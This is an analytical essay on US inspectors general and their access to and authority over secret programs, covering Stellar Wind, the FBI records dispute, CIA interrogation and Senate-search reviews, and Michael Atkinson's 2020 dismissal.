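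Congress ordered a full review in a law that Bush signed on July 10, 2008. The law required the inspectors general of the participating agencies to describe how the program began, what it produced, and who had seen the legal opinions, and to report to the intelligence and judiciary committees of both houses. The five offices interviewed about 200 people and finished a year later. By then the program had ended. Almost eight years had passed since the first order, and the public had known about part of the program for more than three years.

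Even with an act of Congress behind them, the inspectors general could not interview everyone they needed. Ashcroft, Yoo, the Vice President's counsel David Addington, the former White House chief of staff Andrew Card, and the former CIA director George Tenet all declined to be interviewed or did not reply. They had run the program in its first year, and their evidence mattered most. The Justice Department's inspector general wrote that these refusals "hampered" his inquiry into how the government had arrived at its first legal justification. For example, he could not establish how hard Ashcroft had pressed for more lawyers.

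The Office of Professional Responsibility had begun a review but had not finished it when the joint report came out. The full report remained secret for years, and the public had only a short unclassified version. Part of the full report was released after *The New York Times* sued for it, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *DOJ OIG Announces the Release of a Partially Declassified Version*. The department's inspector general had also asked for its declassification.

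### How "all records" came to mean fewer

The FBI dispute was over records that everyone agreed existed. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian on "All Means All"*, Brian, speaking for the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told senators that the FBI had for years given the Justice Department's inspector general free access to some of its most sensitive records. Then its lawyers began to object, citing laws that restrict who may see grand jury evidence, wiretapped conversations, consumer credit information, tax records, and files on child victims, among others. Brian added that nobody had shown that the inspector general's office had mishandled such material.

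The 1978 Act authorises an inspector general to see "all records" and other material about the agency's programs. The FBI's position conflicts with that text but has some support in the secrecy laws, which are also acts of Congress or rules with the same force. The wiretap law, for example, forbids officials to disclose an intercepted conversation except for listed purposes, and helping an inspector general is not one of them. So the 1978 Act required an FBI official to hand over a wiretap transcript that the wiretap law seemed to forbid him to disclose.

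The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel addressed the problem in a July 20, 2015 opinion, *Access of Department of Justice Inspector General to Certain Information*. The opinion dealt with three of the secrecy laws, those on wiretaps, grand juries, and the credit information that the FBI obtains in national security cases. Lawyers usually presume that a general law does not cancel a specific one unless Congress clearly said so. Because the 1978 Act does not mention wiretaps, grand juries or credit reports, the office concluded that the Act did not override the limits in those laws. On this reading, an inspector general had a right to all records except those that some other law protected.

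The inspector general could still see protected material if an exception in the secrecy laws covered him. The wiretap law and the grand jury rule let officials share information for law enforcement, and the office accepted that this covered many of the inspector general's reviews, since they examined law enforcement. But the office ruled out disclosures with only "an attenuated or no connection" to the department's criminal law enforcement, according to Government Executive's *Inspectors General Lose Bid to Expand Access to Agency Documents* (2015). An inquiry into how agents had run a wiretap would qualify, but an inquiry into a supervisor who had punished an employee might not, even if a transcript contained the proof.

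This reading has some merit. Grand jury secrecy protects people whom prosecutors investigated but never charged, and Congress may well have wanted that protection to hold against everyone. Critics such as von Spakovsky and Seibler, in *The Obama Administration's Defiance of Inspectors General*, overstated the opinion when they wrote that officials could now withhold information at their discretion, because it permitted disclosure in most of the cases that mattered to the inspector general. Critics also relied on what Congress had intended. In *The Inspectors General Bring Out the Space Heroes to Defend Full Access* (2015), emptywheel quotes a letter from a former legislator who had helped pass the 1978 Act and remembered it as guaranteeing "unrestricted access to agency records", but a recollection 37 years later is not strong evidence of what a law means.

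The better objection is that the opinion let the Justice Department decide which records its own inspector general could see. Somebody in the department had to judge whether each request was close enough to law enforcement, so he would have to explain his suspicions to the department he was investigating in order to get the evidence for them. *DOJ OIG Releases Statement Regarding OLC's July 23, 2015 Opinion* (2015) argued that the opinion undermined the office's independence. The department then issued new guidance to its staff, calling the inspector general's requests a matter "of the highest priority", but it could still refuse them. By von Spakovsky and Seibler's count, the wait for the opinion alone had taken 14 months.

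Congress had already tried to solve the problem with a clause in the department's spending law for 2015, but the opinion held that this clause did not override the secrecy laws either. The next year's spending law contained a stronger version. In April 2016, the same office's *Effect of Appropriations Rider on Access of DOJ Inspector General* (2016) concluded that the department "may (and must)" disregard the three secrecy laws when the inspector general asked for material, though only until the end of the fiscal year. The lawyers had not changed how they read statutes, but the new clause addressed the conflict clearly enough to change the result.

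In December 2016, Congress made this access permanent by passing the Inspector General Empowerment Act. Inspectors general under the 1978 Act can now generally see records regardless of any other law, unless that law expressly mentions the inspector general and limits access. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2016 Act also freed them from the usual restrictions on comparing different agencies' computer records, which makes it easier to spot a pattern that no single file reveals.

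The Act amended the 1978 law, which does not govern the IC IG or the CIA's inspector general, so an intelligence agency could probably still make the FBI's old argument against either of them.

### Would telling the inspector general have risked a leak?

The FBI dispute took about six years and ended well for the inspector general. He could name the records, publish his objections, and find allies in both parties, and once Congress understood the problem it could fix it with a few words of legislation. None of this was possible at the NSA in early 2002. The agency's inspector general did not yet work under the 1978 Act. The Justice Department's did, but his right to "all records" did not help him learn of a program that his own Attorney General was certifying every few weeks. The IC IG's access clause of 2010 would not have helped either, because it applies only after an inspector general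 asks for something. An inspector general also needs someone to tell him what exists, for instance through a complete list of compartments. An AI company might similarly have to keep an inventory of its projects for an overseer.

The argument against giving anyone such a list is that secrets are safer when fewer people know them. Stellar Wind stayed out of the press for more than four years, and the officials who limited access could fairly call that an achievement. Brenner wrote that Osama bin Laden had stopped using telephones after an earlier leak, so the fear of alerting terrorists had some basis.

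But over 500 people had been cleared for the program by June 2002, according to a passage from the leaked draft quoted by EFF, a digital rights group. The NSA's inspector general was still not one of them. By January 2007 the number had reached 3,000, according to emptywheel's notes. Since the program stayed secret after more than 500 people were cleared, it seems unlikely that clearing the inspector general would have exposed it.

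Brenner's criticism of the program's secrecy carries weight because he defends the need-to-know rule. He blames the loose sharing of files after 2001 for the enormous leaks by Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden, who both had access to material unrelated to their jobs. Yet he thinks a program as big as Stellar Wind was bound to become public. In a 2015 speech reported by The Intercept (2015), he called the decision to keep the bulk collection of telephone records secret a strategic mistake. He thinks the government could have debated the rules in public and kept the methods secret, as it did in 2008, when Congress changed FISA without exposing how the program worked.

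Keeping an inspector general out may make leaks more likely. An employee who is worried about a program has few lawful places to go if nobody independent is cleared to know about it, and a reporter may begin to look like the best option. The evidence on Stellar Wind does not settle whether that happened. It does show that when the inspector general was admitted, the loss of secrecy was limited to him and two colleagues reading the President's orders, which they locked in a safe.

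## The CIA inspector general's findings on interrogation and on the search of Senate computers

Three months after the NSA's inspector general gained access to Stellar Wind, the CIA's head of operations told the CIA's inspector general, John Helgerson, about a secret program to detain and interrogate terrorists. Helgerson investigated it for more than a year and wrote a severe report. He had the access that the NSA's inspector general had lacked, but only the CIA's director could act on most of what he found. A later CIA inspector general, David Buckley, faced the same limit after finding in 2014 that CIA employees had improperly searched files belonging to Senate staff.

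### Why Congress created an independent inspector general

The CIA had an in-house inspector general from 1952. According to Radsan's *One Lantern in the Darkest Night*, the inspector general served at the director's discretion until the statutory office replaced that post. In 1975, according to CIA historians, a presidential commission found that the job changed with each director's management style. A year later, two congressional committees criticised the office for lacking objectivity, independence and authority.

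The Iran-Contra affair finally persuaded Congress to act. Officials in the Reagan administration had secretly sold weapons to Iran and used some of the money to support rebels in Nicaragua, and CIA officers had helped. The congressional committees that investigated the affair concluded in 1987 that the CIA's inspector general "appears not to have had the manpower, resources, or tenacity" to find key facts that other investigators had found. One reason, they said, was that the inspector general, his deputy and their inspectors often went back to work for the parts of the agency they had inspected, so a harsh report could annoy a future boss.

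In 1984 the old office investigated two officers involved in interrogations and the death of one person, and the agency then sent staff to its stations abroad to explain its rules. But the director could replace the inspector general at any time, so the office was poorly placed to investigate something the director wanted to keep quiet.

William Webster, then CIA director, testified against a bill to create an independent inspector general's office, according to a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing record, but Congress created the office in November 1989. In *Inspector General in the CIA Compared to Other Statutory Inspectors General*, Kaiser (1989) judged that the new office had more autonomy than the in-house office but less than inspectors general under the 1978 Act.

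### How Helgerson's office learned of the interrogations

In March 2002 the CIA captured Abu Zubaydah, whom it believed to be a senior al-Qaeda figure. That August, Justice Department lawyers approved ten "enhanced interrogation techniques" for use on him. The harshest was the waterboard, in which interrogators pour water over a cloth on a bound prisoner's face to make him feel he is drowning.

According to the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities* (2004), the head of operations told the office about the program in November 2002, after interrogators had finished using the waterboard on Abu Zubaydah. In January 2003 he asked it to investigate reports that staff had used unauthorised techniques on a second prisoner, Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri. Other employees had separately told the office they feared the agency was violating human rights.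 Helgerson then opened a review of the whole program.

Newly arrived officers on temporary duty at the secret site learned that a colleague had threatened al-Nashiri with an unloaded handgun and a power drill, and they told headquarters. Neither the colleague nor the official who had consented to the threats had reported them. Helgerson's office therefore depended on staff who were close enough to hear about the abuse but had not taken part in it.

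It also helped that many people in the program were worried about their own position. Several told the investigators, unprompted, that they feared prosecution and doubted the agency would stand behind them. Officers with such fears have a reason to want an independent record, as NSA staff did when Brenner warned them that they would one day have to testify.

The CIA Office of Inspector General collected more than 38,000 pages of documents and conducted over 100 interviews, including one with the director, George Tenet. Tenet later declined to speak to the inspectors general who reviewed Stellar Wind. By then he had left the government, so his job no longer depended on cooperating.

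### What the office found

The Justice Department's approval relied on the CIA's description of its plans. The agency had told the lawyers that it would not repeat the techniques much, because they lose their effect. Helgerson's office counted at least 83 uses of the waterboard on Abu Zubaydah in August 2002, most of them shorter than ten seconds, and 183 on Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the planner of the September 11 attacks, in March 2003. Interrogators also used far more water than the lawyers had been led to expect, and one of them explained that the CIA's version was different because it was "for real".

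The CIA had also assured the lawyers that the waterboard was safe, citing its use in a military course that teaches American personnel to resist captors. The agency's medical office had no part in that assessment, and its staff later told the investigators that the course differed so much from what the interrogators did that the comparison was almost irrelevant.

Interrogators had filmed many of the sessions. A CIA lawyer reviewed the 92 tapes in late 2002 and reported that the interrogators had followed the Justice Department's guidance. Helgerson's staff watched the same tapes in May 2003 and found that the interrogators had not. They also found that 11 tapes were blank, two more were nearly blank and two were broken. They compared the tapes with written logs and identified a 21-hour gap that included two waterboard sessions. This is good evidence for having an independent office, because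 the agency's lawyer had access to the same tapes and missed the problem. The CIA destroyed the tapes in 2005, which makes the inspector general's description of them more valuable.

The office found improvised methods that were not on the approved list, including mock executions and threats against prisoners' families. The director did not issue formal guidelines until January 2003, after much of this had happened. The CIA Office of Inspector General (2004) also reported that headquarters tended to assume that a prisoner who did not answer a question was hiding something, and would then recommend more of the harsh techniques. Some field interrogators thought there was little evidence for this assumption.

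Helgerson had "no doubt" that detaining and questioning terrorists had produced useful intelligence, including over 3,000 reports by April 2003, but he could not show that the harsh techniques were responsible for it. He also found no evidence that the plots the prisoners described were imminent.

Even the favourable part of the inspector general's findings may have relied on inaccurate information. The Senate Intelligence Committee later studied more than six million pages of CIA records. It found that the CIA had given inaccurate information to the inspector general, among others, according to MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014). This information included exaggerated claims about plots that the techniques had stopped, according to the extracts in Reuters' *U.S. Senate report on CIA practices*. The CIA disputed much of the committee's report.

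If the committee was right, the case shows a weakness in the access certification. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Director of Central Intelligence* (2004) covers the months in which Helgerson finished the review, and in it he certified that his office had "full and direct access" to all relevant information. That may well have been true, but an inspector general can read every file and still repeat a false claim that agency staff wrote into one.

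### What followed the 2004 review

Helgerson finished the review on May 7, 2004. Ten days later he sent a copy to the Intelligence Oversight Board, whose chairman had requested it (CIA Office of Inspector General, *Letter re Final Report of Special Review*, 2004). The board is a White House panel that advises the President on possible illegality in intelligence work. The chairman and vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee received the review in June. Most of the committee's other members did not learn about the program until the day President Bush disclosed it to the public, in September 2006.

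Helgerson wrote in his semiannual report that Tenet generally agreed with a review's recommendations and had ordered some action. The review appears to be this one. The decisions about individual incidents were less impressive.

| What the office reported | What the authorities did |
|---|---|
| An officer threatened al-Nashiri with a handgun and a power drill | The Justice Department declined to prosecute in September 2003 and returned the matter to the CIA |
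| An officer pressed on a prisoner's neck arteries until he began to pass out, three times | The CIA advised that the technique was not authorised |
| An officer hit an Afghan teacher with a rifle butt in front of 200 students | The CIA brought him home, counselled him and gave him a domestic post |
| A contractor allegedly beat an Afghan prisoner, who died in custody | The CIA did not renew his contract, and he faced assault charges in June 2004 |

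The contractor, David Passaro, was still the only person from the CIA to have been prosecuted for abusing prisoners when MPR News' *CIA report* (2009) appeared five years later. Leon Panetta, then the CIA's director, said the agency had disciplined some officers for going beyond the approved methods.

In the review, Helgerson also pointed out that the Justice Department's opinion covered torture but not the torture treaty's separate ban on "cruel, inhuman or degrading" treatment, and that it no longer matched what interrogators were doing. In May 2005 the department responded with new opinions that addressed both points but approved the techniques again. An inspector general can show that a legal opinion is out of date, but the government's lawyers may then write another that reaches the same answer. The program ended in January 2009, when President Obama banned the techniques.

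The public waited more than five years for a readable version. In 2008, the government released a copy with nearly everything blacked out, including all the conclusions and recommendations. According to FindLaw, the fuller version came only after another year of litigation by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and a court order. The government published it in August 2009, and on the same day Attorney General Eric Holder appointed a prosecutor, John Durham, to look into the abuses. Human Rights Watch (2009) cited news reports that Holder's disgust at the review had strongly influenced him. But Holder had already ruled out prosecuting anyone who had followed the earlier legal advice in good faith, and Durham's investigation ended in 2012 without charges.

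### The director's inquiry into the inspector general

Helgerson's office also examined the CIA's failures before September 11. Its *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) concluded that some officers had not done their jobs satisfactorily and recommended that the director set up a board to judge them. These officers included Tenet, so the inspector general was asking a director to have a predecessor judged. Tenet's successor, Porter Goss, refused, arguing that punishing the officers would teach junior staff to avoid risks. Goss's successor, Michael Hayden, also refused, according to Talking Points Memo's *Hayden vs. Helgerson*.

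In 2007 Hayden ordered an inquiry into Helgerson's office. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that senior operations officers had prompted it by complaining that Helgerson's reviews of the secret prisons had treated them unfairly. Hayden told the television interviewer Charlie Rose that what he had heard about Helgerson's conduct had "raised questions in my mind", but gave no details. He put the inquiry under Robert Deitz, who had been his general counsel when he ran the NSA. Deitz's office there had checked Stellar Wind while the NSA's inspector general was shut out.

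Hayden's critics worried that the inquiry would give witnesses in later investigations less reason to speak frankly, since the director might side with officers who complained about the inspector general. Frederick Hitz, a former CIA inspector general, called the inquiry "a terrible idea", according to Democracy Now!'s *CIA Orders Investigation of Top Watchdog* (2007). Silvestre Reyes, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, found it "troubling" and promised to defend the office's independence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers criticize CIA inquiry*. The agency's spokesman told CBS News that Deitz believed absolutely in an independent inspector general, and that the agency had briefed congressional aides.

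Hayden had a fair point, because an inspector general can ruin a career with a careless report, and someone should be able to check the office's work. But a director whose program has just been criticized is a poor choice to do it. Inspectors general already reviewed one another, and Helgerson's counsel had recently joined staff from other agencies in reviewing the inspector general's office at the National Reconnaissance Office. A peer review might not have settled complaints about unfair treatment, but it would have been a better first step.

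If Hayden had used his veto to stop the prison reviews, he would have had to explain the decision to the intelligence committees, but the inquiry into the inspector general's office could discourage its staff without requiring him to do so.

The inquiry ended in a negotiated settlement. In early 2008 Hayden announced changes, including a quality-control officer and an ombudsman to hear complaints about the office. He presented them as steps Helgerson had chosen to take, although, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA places controls on its inspector general*, Helgerson had privately told congressional officials he was concerned about the inquiry. Some of the changes may have been improvements. They evidently did not make the office timid, because six years later it investigated a search the CIA had carried out in a dispute with the Senate.

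### The search of the Senate committee's files

For the Senate committee's study of the interrogation program, the CIA had set up a computer network at one of its own sites, with a separate drive for the committee's staff. In January 2014 the agency's director, John Brennan, told the committee's leaders that CIA personnel had searched the staff's side of the network. The agency suspected that the staff had obtained an internal review it had not meant to share. The committee's chairman, Dianne Feinstein, said the review agreed with some of the committee's harshest findings. In March she said on the Senate floor that the agency might have broken the law and violated the Constitution. Brennan denied that the CIA had hacked into Senate computers.

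Buckley's office published a one-page summary of its investigation on July 31. It found that five CIA employees (two lawyers and three computer specialists) had improperly accessed the committee staff's drive or caused others to do so. The agency's security office had also searched the staff's emails on the network, unaware that Brennan had ordered a halt. The CIA had reported the Senate staff to the Justice Department for a possible crime, but Buckley found that the report rested on inaccurate information. He also found that the three computer specialists had lacked candour in interviews with his investigators.

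Brennan had already told Feinstein and the committee's senior Republican about the findings and apologised to them. The findings were a success for the office because the agency's own inspector general had confirmed the central part of Feinstein's complaint, when a few months earlier the public had only her word against Brennan's. The Justice Department had already declined to open a criminal investigation of either side.

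Brennan then appointed an accountability board to decide what should happen to the five employees. Evan Bayh, a former Democratic senator who had served on the intelligence committee, chaired it, and the other members were a former White House counsel and three CIA officers. In January 2015 the board recommended no discipline. It found that the CIA and the committee had never clearly agreed how to handle a suspected security breach on the shared network, and that the employees had acted reasonably and without bad faith in an unprecedented situation. Feinstein was disappointed that nobody would be held accountable for the search.

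### Why the board could set the findings aside

The board needed no special power to do this, because the CIA's inspector general, like the others, can only recommend action. The U.S. Code lets the director decide whether to punish even an employee who refuses to cooperate with an investigation. Brennan could therefore take advice about the five employees from anyone, including a board that disagreed with Buckley about the facts.

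There is a good argument for dividing the work this way. An inspector general who both investigated and punished people would be prosecutor and judge in the same case, and would find it hard to admit a mistake. The accused deserve a review by someone who did not build the case against them. The board's main point was also reasonable, since someone who breaks an unclear rule may not deserve punishment.

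The problem is that Brennan chose the people who would decide whether the search deserved punishment, though it had served the agency's side of a dispute in which he was a leading participant. Bayh gave the board some independence, but three of its five members worked for the agency. Congress could have required someone outside the CIA to choose the members, or required the director to give the committees written reasons whenever he rejected an inspector general's findings about a person. A director has to give such reasons for stopping an investigation, but not for disregarding its findings once it is finished.

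These cases do not support the strongest claims for the office. Radsan concluded that the independent inspector general had not exposed major failings that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and he called the results "mixed" at best. The interrogation review seems to be a partial exception. Others knew about the waterboard, but Helgerson's staff counted its uses and noticed that the tapes contradicted the lawyer's report. Their work gave later investigators reliable findings to start from.

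Still, in both cases the inspector general's findings had the most effect once people outside the CIA learned of them. The 2004 review led to a criminal inquiry only after a new administration had taken office and a court had ordered the review's release. Buckley's findings led Brennan to apologize even before the summary came out, probably because the injured party was a Senate committee, which had a standing in Washington that the prisoners at the secret sites lacked.

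Buckley left the CIA the same month the board's report came out. There is no public evidence that anyone forced him out, but the agency then went without a Senate-confirmed inspector general until 2021.

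## The removal of Michael Atkinson in April 2020

Helgerson and Buckley both embarrassed the CIA, and as far as the public record shows, neither lost his job for it. President Donald Trump appointed Michael Atkinson IC IG in 2018, according to CBS News' *Fired intelligence community watchdog breaks silence*, and dismissed him on April 3, 2020. Seven months before his dismissal, Atkinson had told the House Intelligence Committee that the acting director of national intelligence was withholding an employee's complaint about Trump.

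### The complaint and Atkinson's review

On July 25, 2019, Trump spoke by telephone with Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's new president. On August 12, an intelligence employee sent Atkinson's office a complaint addressed to the chairmen of the two intelligence committees. The employee alleged that Trump had pressed Zelenskyy to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the 2020 election, and Biden's son Hunter. The employee had not heard the call but had learned of it from several White House officials, whose accounts matched.

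The employee also alleged a misuse of secrecy. White House lawyers had reportedly told officials to move the transcript from the usual computer system to one reserved for the most tightly restricted intelligence, such as covert action. One White House official considered this an abuse because nothing in the call was sensitive for national security. If that is right, officials used a system meant to keep secrets from spies to hide an embarrassing record from other officials. The move came too late to keep the call secret, because the White House had expected a routine call and about a dozen officials had listened to it.

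Atkinson took the full 14 days he had to decide whether the complaint appeared credible. He gave his reasons in an August 26 letter to Joseph Maguire, the acting DNI (Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, 2019). The employee had authorised access to the sources cited in the complaint and knew the subject well, and other information that Atkinson's office had gathered supported the allegation about the call. Atkinson also reported that the employee was not a direct witness and that there were signs of "an arguable political bias" in favour of a rival candidate. He still found that the complaint appeared credible, because the other information did not depend on the employee's motives.

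Atkinson had not asked for the White House's records of the call because he expected lengthy negotiations over them and thought it highly unlikely that he would get them in the time the law allowed. On August 26, he did request the records from the White House Counsel, with a notice to preserve them for any later investigation.

It was less clear whether the complaint was an urgent concern. Under the definition in force until 2022, it had to involve classified information and relate to the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity within the DNI's authority. A president's diplomatic call does not obviously fit. Atkinson reasoned that a senior official who sought foreign help in an election might break campaign finance law, and would be vulnerable to foreign intelligence services that knew about it. Countering foreign interference in elections was part of the DNI's job.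 Trump had ordered the DNI in 2018 to assess such interference after every election, and in July 2019 Dan Coats, then the DNI, had created a post to deal with election threats.

### The Justice Department's opinion

Maguire had seven days, until September 2, to forward the complaint to the committees. His office asked the Justice Department whether he had to forward it. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which had also written the opinions on Stellar Wind and the FBI's records, answered on September 3 that he did not.

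The Office of Legal Counsel's *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) starts from the laws on intelligence, which define an "intelligence activity" as something that the intelligence agencies do. The President does not belong to the intelligence community, and his call was not an intelligence operation. Even if the DNI was responsible for countering election interference, the lawyers argued, the IC IG's job was to check how the DNI did that work, not to investigate the interference himself. They cited the older opinion that stopped the Labor Department's inspector general from carrying out the department's own regulatory investigations. They accepted that an outsider's conduct could qualify, for example if the outsider conspired with an intelligence employee or defrauded an intelligence agency, but they saw nothing of that kind here.

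They then turned to the procedure, in which every step depends on an employee having reported an urgent concern. They concluded that if the complaint is about something else, none of the later duties apply, even when the IC IG has found the complaint credible.

The argument about the definition is fairly persuasive as a reading of the words Congress chose. On Atkinson's reading, many things that officials say to foreign governments could become intelligence matters. The argument about procedure is weaker. Under the law, the director "shall" forward what the IC IG sent, and nothing in it specified who decides whether a complaint fits the definition. If the director decides, he can in effect block a complaint without using the formal veto or explaining himself to the committees. Congress has since given that decision to the IC IG alone.

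The lawyers wrote that an IC IG who learns of a possible crime outside the intelligence community should refer it to the Justice Department, and they had passed the complaint to the department's Criminal Division. But the employee had alleged that Trump asked for Ukrainian investigators to meet the Attorney General, William Barr, who ran that department. Nothing in the published papers shows that Barr influenced the opinion. Still, a complaint that names the head of a department should also be sent to someone outside it, and the intelligence committees were the obvious choice.

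Roughly 70 other inspectors general criticised the opinion that October and warned that it would leave employees uncertain about whether to file complaints, according to The Washington Times (2019). Their council, CIGIE, wrote that the Justice Department had "effectively overruled" Atkinson. The Office of Legal Counsel (2019) stood by its opinion in a reply of October 25, pointing out that the employee's information seemed to come from White House officials and press reports, not from any intelligence operation.

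### How the committees found out

By the time of that exchange, the complaint was public. On September 9, Atkinson had written to Adam Schiff, the Democratic chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, and Devin Nunes, its senior Republican. He told them that he had received a complaint and found it to be a credible urgent concern, and that Maguire had not forwarded it, but he did not reveal its subject. Atkinson believed that Maguire was acting in good faith, but noted that earlier complaints had gone to the committees even when the inspector general's office had decided that they were not urgent concerns. An employee whose complaint Atkinson had accepted was therefore worse off than employees whose complaints the office had rejected.

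Schiff asked for the complaint the next day. On September 13 he issued a subpoena, with a letter telling Maguire that the seven days had passed (Schiff, 2019). The same day, Maguire's general counsel, Jason Klitenic, wrote to both committees to explain the decision (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2019). He repeated the Justice Department's argument and added two more. He said the complaint contained confidential and possibly privileged communications by people outside the intelligence community, which the director could not release on his own authority. He also argued that the law would infringe the President's constitutional control over secrets if it gave employees a right to send classified information to Congress whenever they chose.

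Klitenic could cite both the Clinton and Obama administrations for the constitutional point. But in this case, the President's control over information protected the President himself. Maguire reported to the subject of the complaint, and in Klitenic's view he needed someone else's permission to pass the complaint on.

On September 17, Atkinson wrote to the House committee again, this time under the clause of section 3033 that requires the IC IG to report any unresolved disagreement with the director that affects the office's work. In the letter, he accepted that the Justice Department's conclusion bound him, although he disagreed with it. He had asked Maguire for permission to tell the committee at least the general subject of the complaint, and had not received it. He also worried that the employee, who had used the official route in good faith, might now lack legal protection against reprisal.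 Maguire had personally promised to protect the employee, but Atkinson pointed out that nobody could enforce that promise in court.

The committee published both letters on September 19. It received the complaint late on September 25, according to a press release reproduced in The Black Vault's *Whistleblower Complaint Against President Donald Trump*. This was 23 days after the legal deadline. The committee released the complaint the next morning, shortly before Maguire testified. By then the dispute had led to a formal impeachment inquiry (Euronews, 2019).

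Atkinson could not hand over the complaint or take the director to court, but the 2010 law let him tell the committee that a complaint existed and that he and the director disagreed about it. This part of the law worked because his letters, which revealed no secrets, were enough for a chairman who could issue subpoenas and call hearings. Trump's opponents also controlled the House, which helped. If Trump's party had held the majority on both committees, the letters might have had much less effect.

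### The dismissal

The House impeached Trump in December 2019, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020. Late on Friday, April 3, he told the intelligence committees by letter that he would remove Atkinson in 30 days. Axios' *Trump ousting intelligence community inspector general* (2020) quotes the letter, in which he wrote that it was vital to have "the fullest confidence" in inspectors general and that he no longer had it in Atkinson. He gave no other reason.

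Trump put Atkinson on paid leave at once, so he did not work through the 30-day notice period. Thomas Monheim, a career intelligence official who had been general counsel of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and deputy general counsel at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, became the acting inspector general.

Trump spoke more openly in person on Saturday, calling Atkinson "a total disgrace" who had taken "a fake report" to Congress. TribLive took the remarks as confirmation that the dismissal was retaliatory. According to MPR News' *Trump calls fired watchdog in impeachment probe a 'disgrace'* (2020), Trump also suggested that Atkinson should have discussed the complaint with him first. Section 3033 contains no such step, which would be strange because an employee who complains about an official would hardly want that official to hear of it first. According to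 Klitenic, Atkinson consulted the director's office and then told the House committee that the report existed. The director's office, not Atkinson, delivered it to Congress.

In a statement that Sunday, Atkinson said it was hard not to think that he had lost the President's confidence by "having faithfully discharged my legal obligations" (CNN, *Former intelligence community watchdog addresses recent firing*, 2020). The day before, Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, had praised Atkinson's integrity, including in his handling of the Ukraine complaint, in a statement issued through CIGIE (2020).

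On April 8, senators from both parties asked Trump for a fuller explanation. They argued that Congress had intended an inspector general to be removed only on clear evidence of wrongdoing or failure to do the job (Office of Senator Warner, 2020). They also objected to the immediate leave, which took Atkinson off the job before the 30 days were up. Susan Collins, a Republican, had already called the removal unwarranted and said she did not find the President's rationale persuasive (Office of Senator Collins, 2020).

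### What the law required in 2020

Under section 3033, only the President could remove the IC IG, and the President had to give the intelligence committees "the reasons for the removal" in writing at least 30 days before it took effect. The rule did not prohibit "a personnel action otherwise authorized by law, other than transfer or removal."

That last sentence made the leave possible, because leave is a personnel action but neither a transfer nor a removal. An IC IG on leave keeps the title and salary but loses the use of the office, including its files and staff. The obvious purpose of a notice period is to give Congress time to ask questions while the inspector general is still at work. The committees still had 30 days to question the President's decision, but Atkinson could not use that time to finish an inquiry or send them another report.

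President Obama had done the same thing in 2009 to Gerald Walpin, the inspector general of the Corporation for National and Community Service, a federal agency that funds volunteer programs. Walpin sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him in 2011. It held that the notice rule entitled Walpin to keep his title for the 30 days, but not to keep working. It also held that Obama met the "minimal statutory mandate" to give reasons by writing that he no longer had the fullest confidence in Walpin. Trump's letter used nearly the same words, presumably on purpose. The White House (2020) relied heavily on this case when it answered the senators.

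The *Walpin* ruling interpreted the 1978 Act, which did not govern Atkinson, although the White House argued as if it did. This probably makes little difference, because the rule that did govern him was almost identical, except that notice went to the intelligence committees instead of both houses of Congress.

The law did not demand detail or limit the reasons a president could have, so a bare loss of confidence arguably satisfied it. Atkinson said he understood that a president could remove inspectors general "for cause", according to Good Morning America's *Inspector general fired by Trump urges whistleblowers to keep speaking out*, but the law did not mention cause. For the 1978 Act, the White House could quote a 1977 House committee report, which accepted that the President might remove any inspector general "at any time." Still, one can see why the senators objected. Any president who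 dismisses an inspector general has lost confidence in them, and it seems unlikely that Congress would have required written reasons only to learn what it could have guessed.

### Whether the dismissal was justified

The White House mainly argued that the Constitution gives the President the executive power. Inspectors general are executive officials, and the President answers to voters for what they do, so on this view he must be able to dismiss them. Presidents of both parties have resisted limits on such dismissals. In 1977 President Carter's Justice Department thought that even a duty to report removals to Congress was improper. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush signed the law that created the CIA's independent inspector general, but said he would explain any removal out of courtesy, not because the law obliged him to.

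This argument is serious, because somebody has to be able to dismiss an inspector general who is lazy or incompetent. It establishes that Trump could remove Atkinson, but not that he had a good reason, and the White House's letter did not give one.

Republicans in Congress had already given some possible reasons for removing Atkinson. His office's form for urgent concerns had once said that the IC IG could not find a complaint credible unless the employee had first-hand knowledge. McCarthy, Nunes and Jordan (2019) noticed that this requirement was missing from a version marked August 2019, whose file properties gave a creation date of September 24. They asked whether the office had changed its rules to suit this complaint. Republican senators Johnson, Grassley and Lee (2019) asked Atkinson similar questions and were not satisfied with his public answer. According to Ross (2019), Senator Tom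 Cotton complained that Atkinson would not tell the Senate Intelligence Committee what he had meant by "arguable political bias", and called his testimony "evasive" and "obstructive".

The question about the form deserved an answer, because changing a form during a dispute invites suspicion. But the office had set the requirement itself. The test in Section 3033 is only whether a complaint "appears credible", and Atkinson had told Maguire in August that the employee was not a direct witness. Any bias on the employee's part would not make the complaint false, and the White House's own record of the call, published on September 25, showed Trump asking Zelenskyy to look into the Bidens. Cotton's criticism is harder to judge because the hearing was closed. Atkinson may have been protecting the employee's identity, as the law required.

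The Justice Department's lawyers had a reasonable case that Atkinson had stretched the definition of an urgent concern. But he took his disagreement to the people the law required him to tell, and he kept the subject of the complaint secret when Maguire didn't authorise him to reveal it. An official out to damage a president would not behave that way. Senator Charles Grassley, who had pressed Atkinson about the form six months earlier, signed the letter of April 8, so he evidently did not think the questions he had raised were grounds for dismissal.

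The best evidence that the dismissal was a punishment is that Trump talked about the complaint when reporters asked him about it. His written reason mentioned only a lack of confidence. The 2010 law forbids reprisal against an employee who makes a complaint, but not against the inspector general who passes it on.

The dismissal came too late to stop the complaint, which had been public for six months. If it affected oversight, it did so through later inspectors general, who now knew they could be dismissed for reporting a disagreement over a president's conduct. The New York City Bar Association called for Congress to investigate, and Schiff demanded documents from Richard Grenell, who had replaced Maguire as acting director. The White House answered the senators on May 26, three weeks after Atkinson's removal took effect. Its five-page reply did not name anything he had done wrong.

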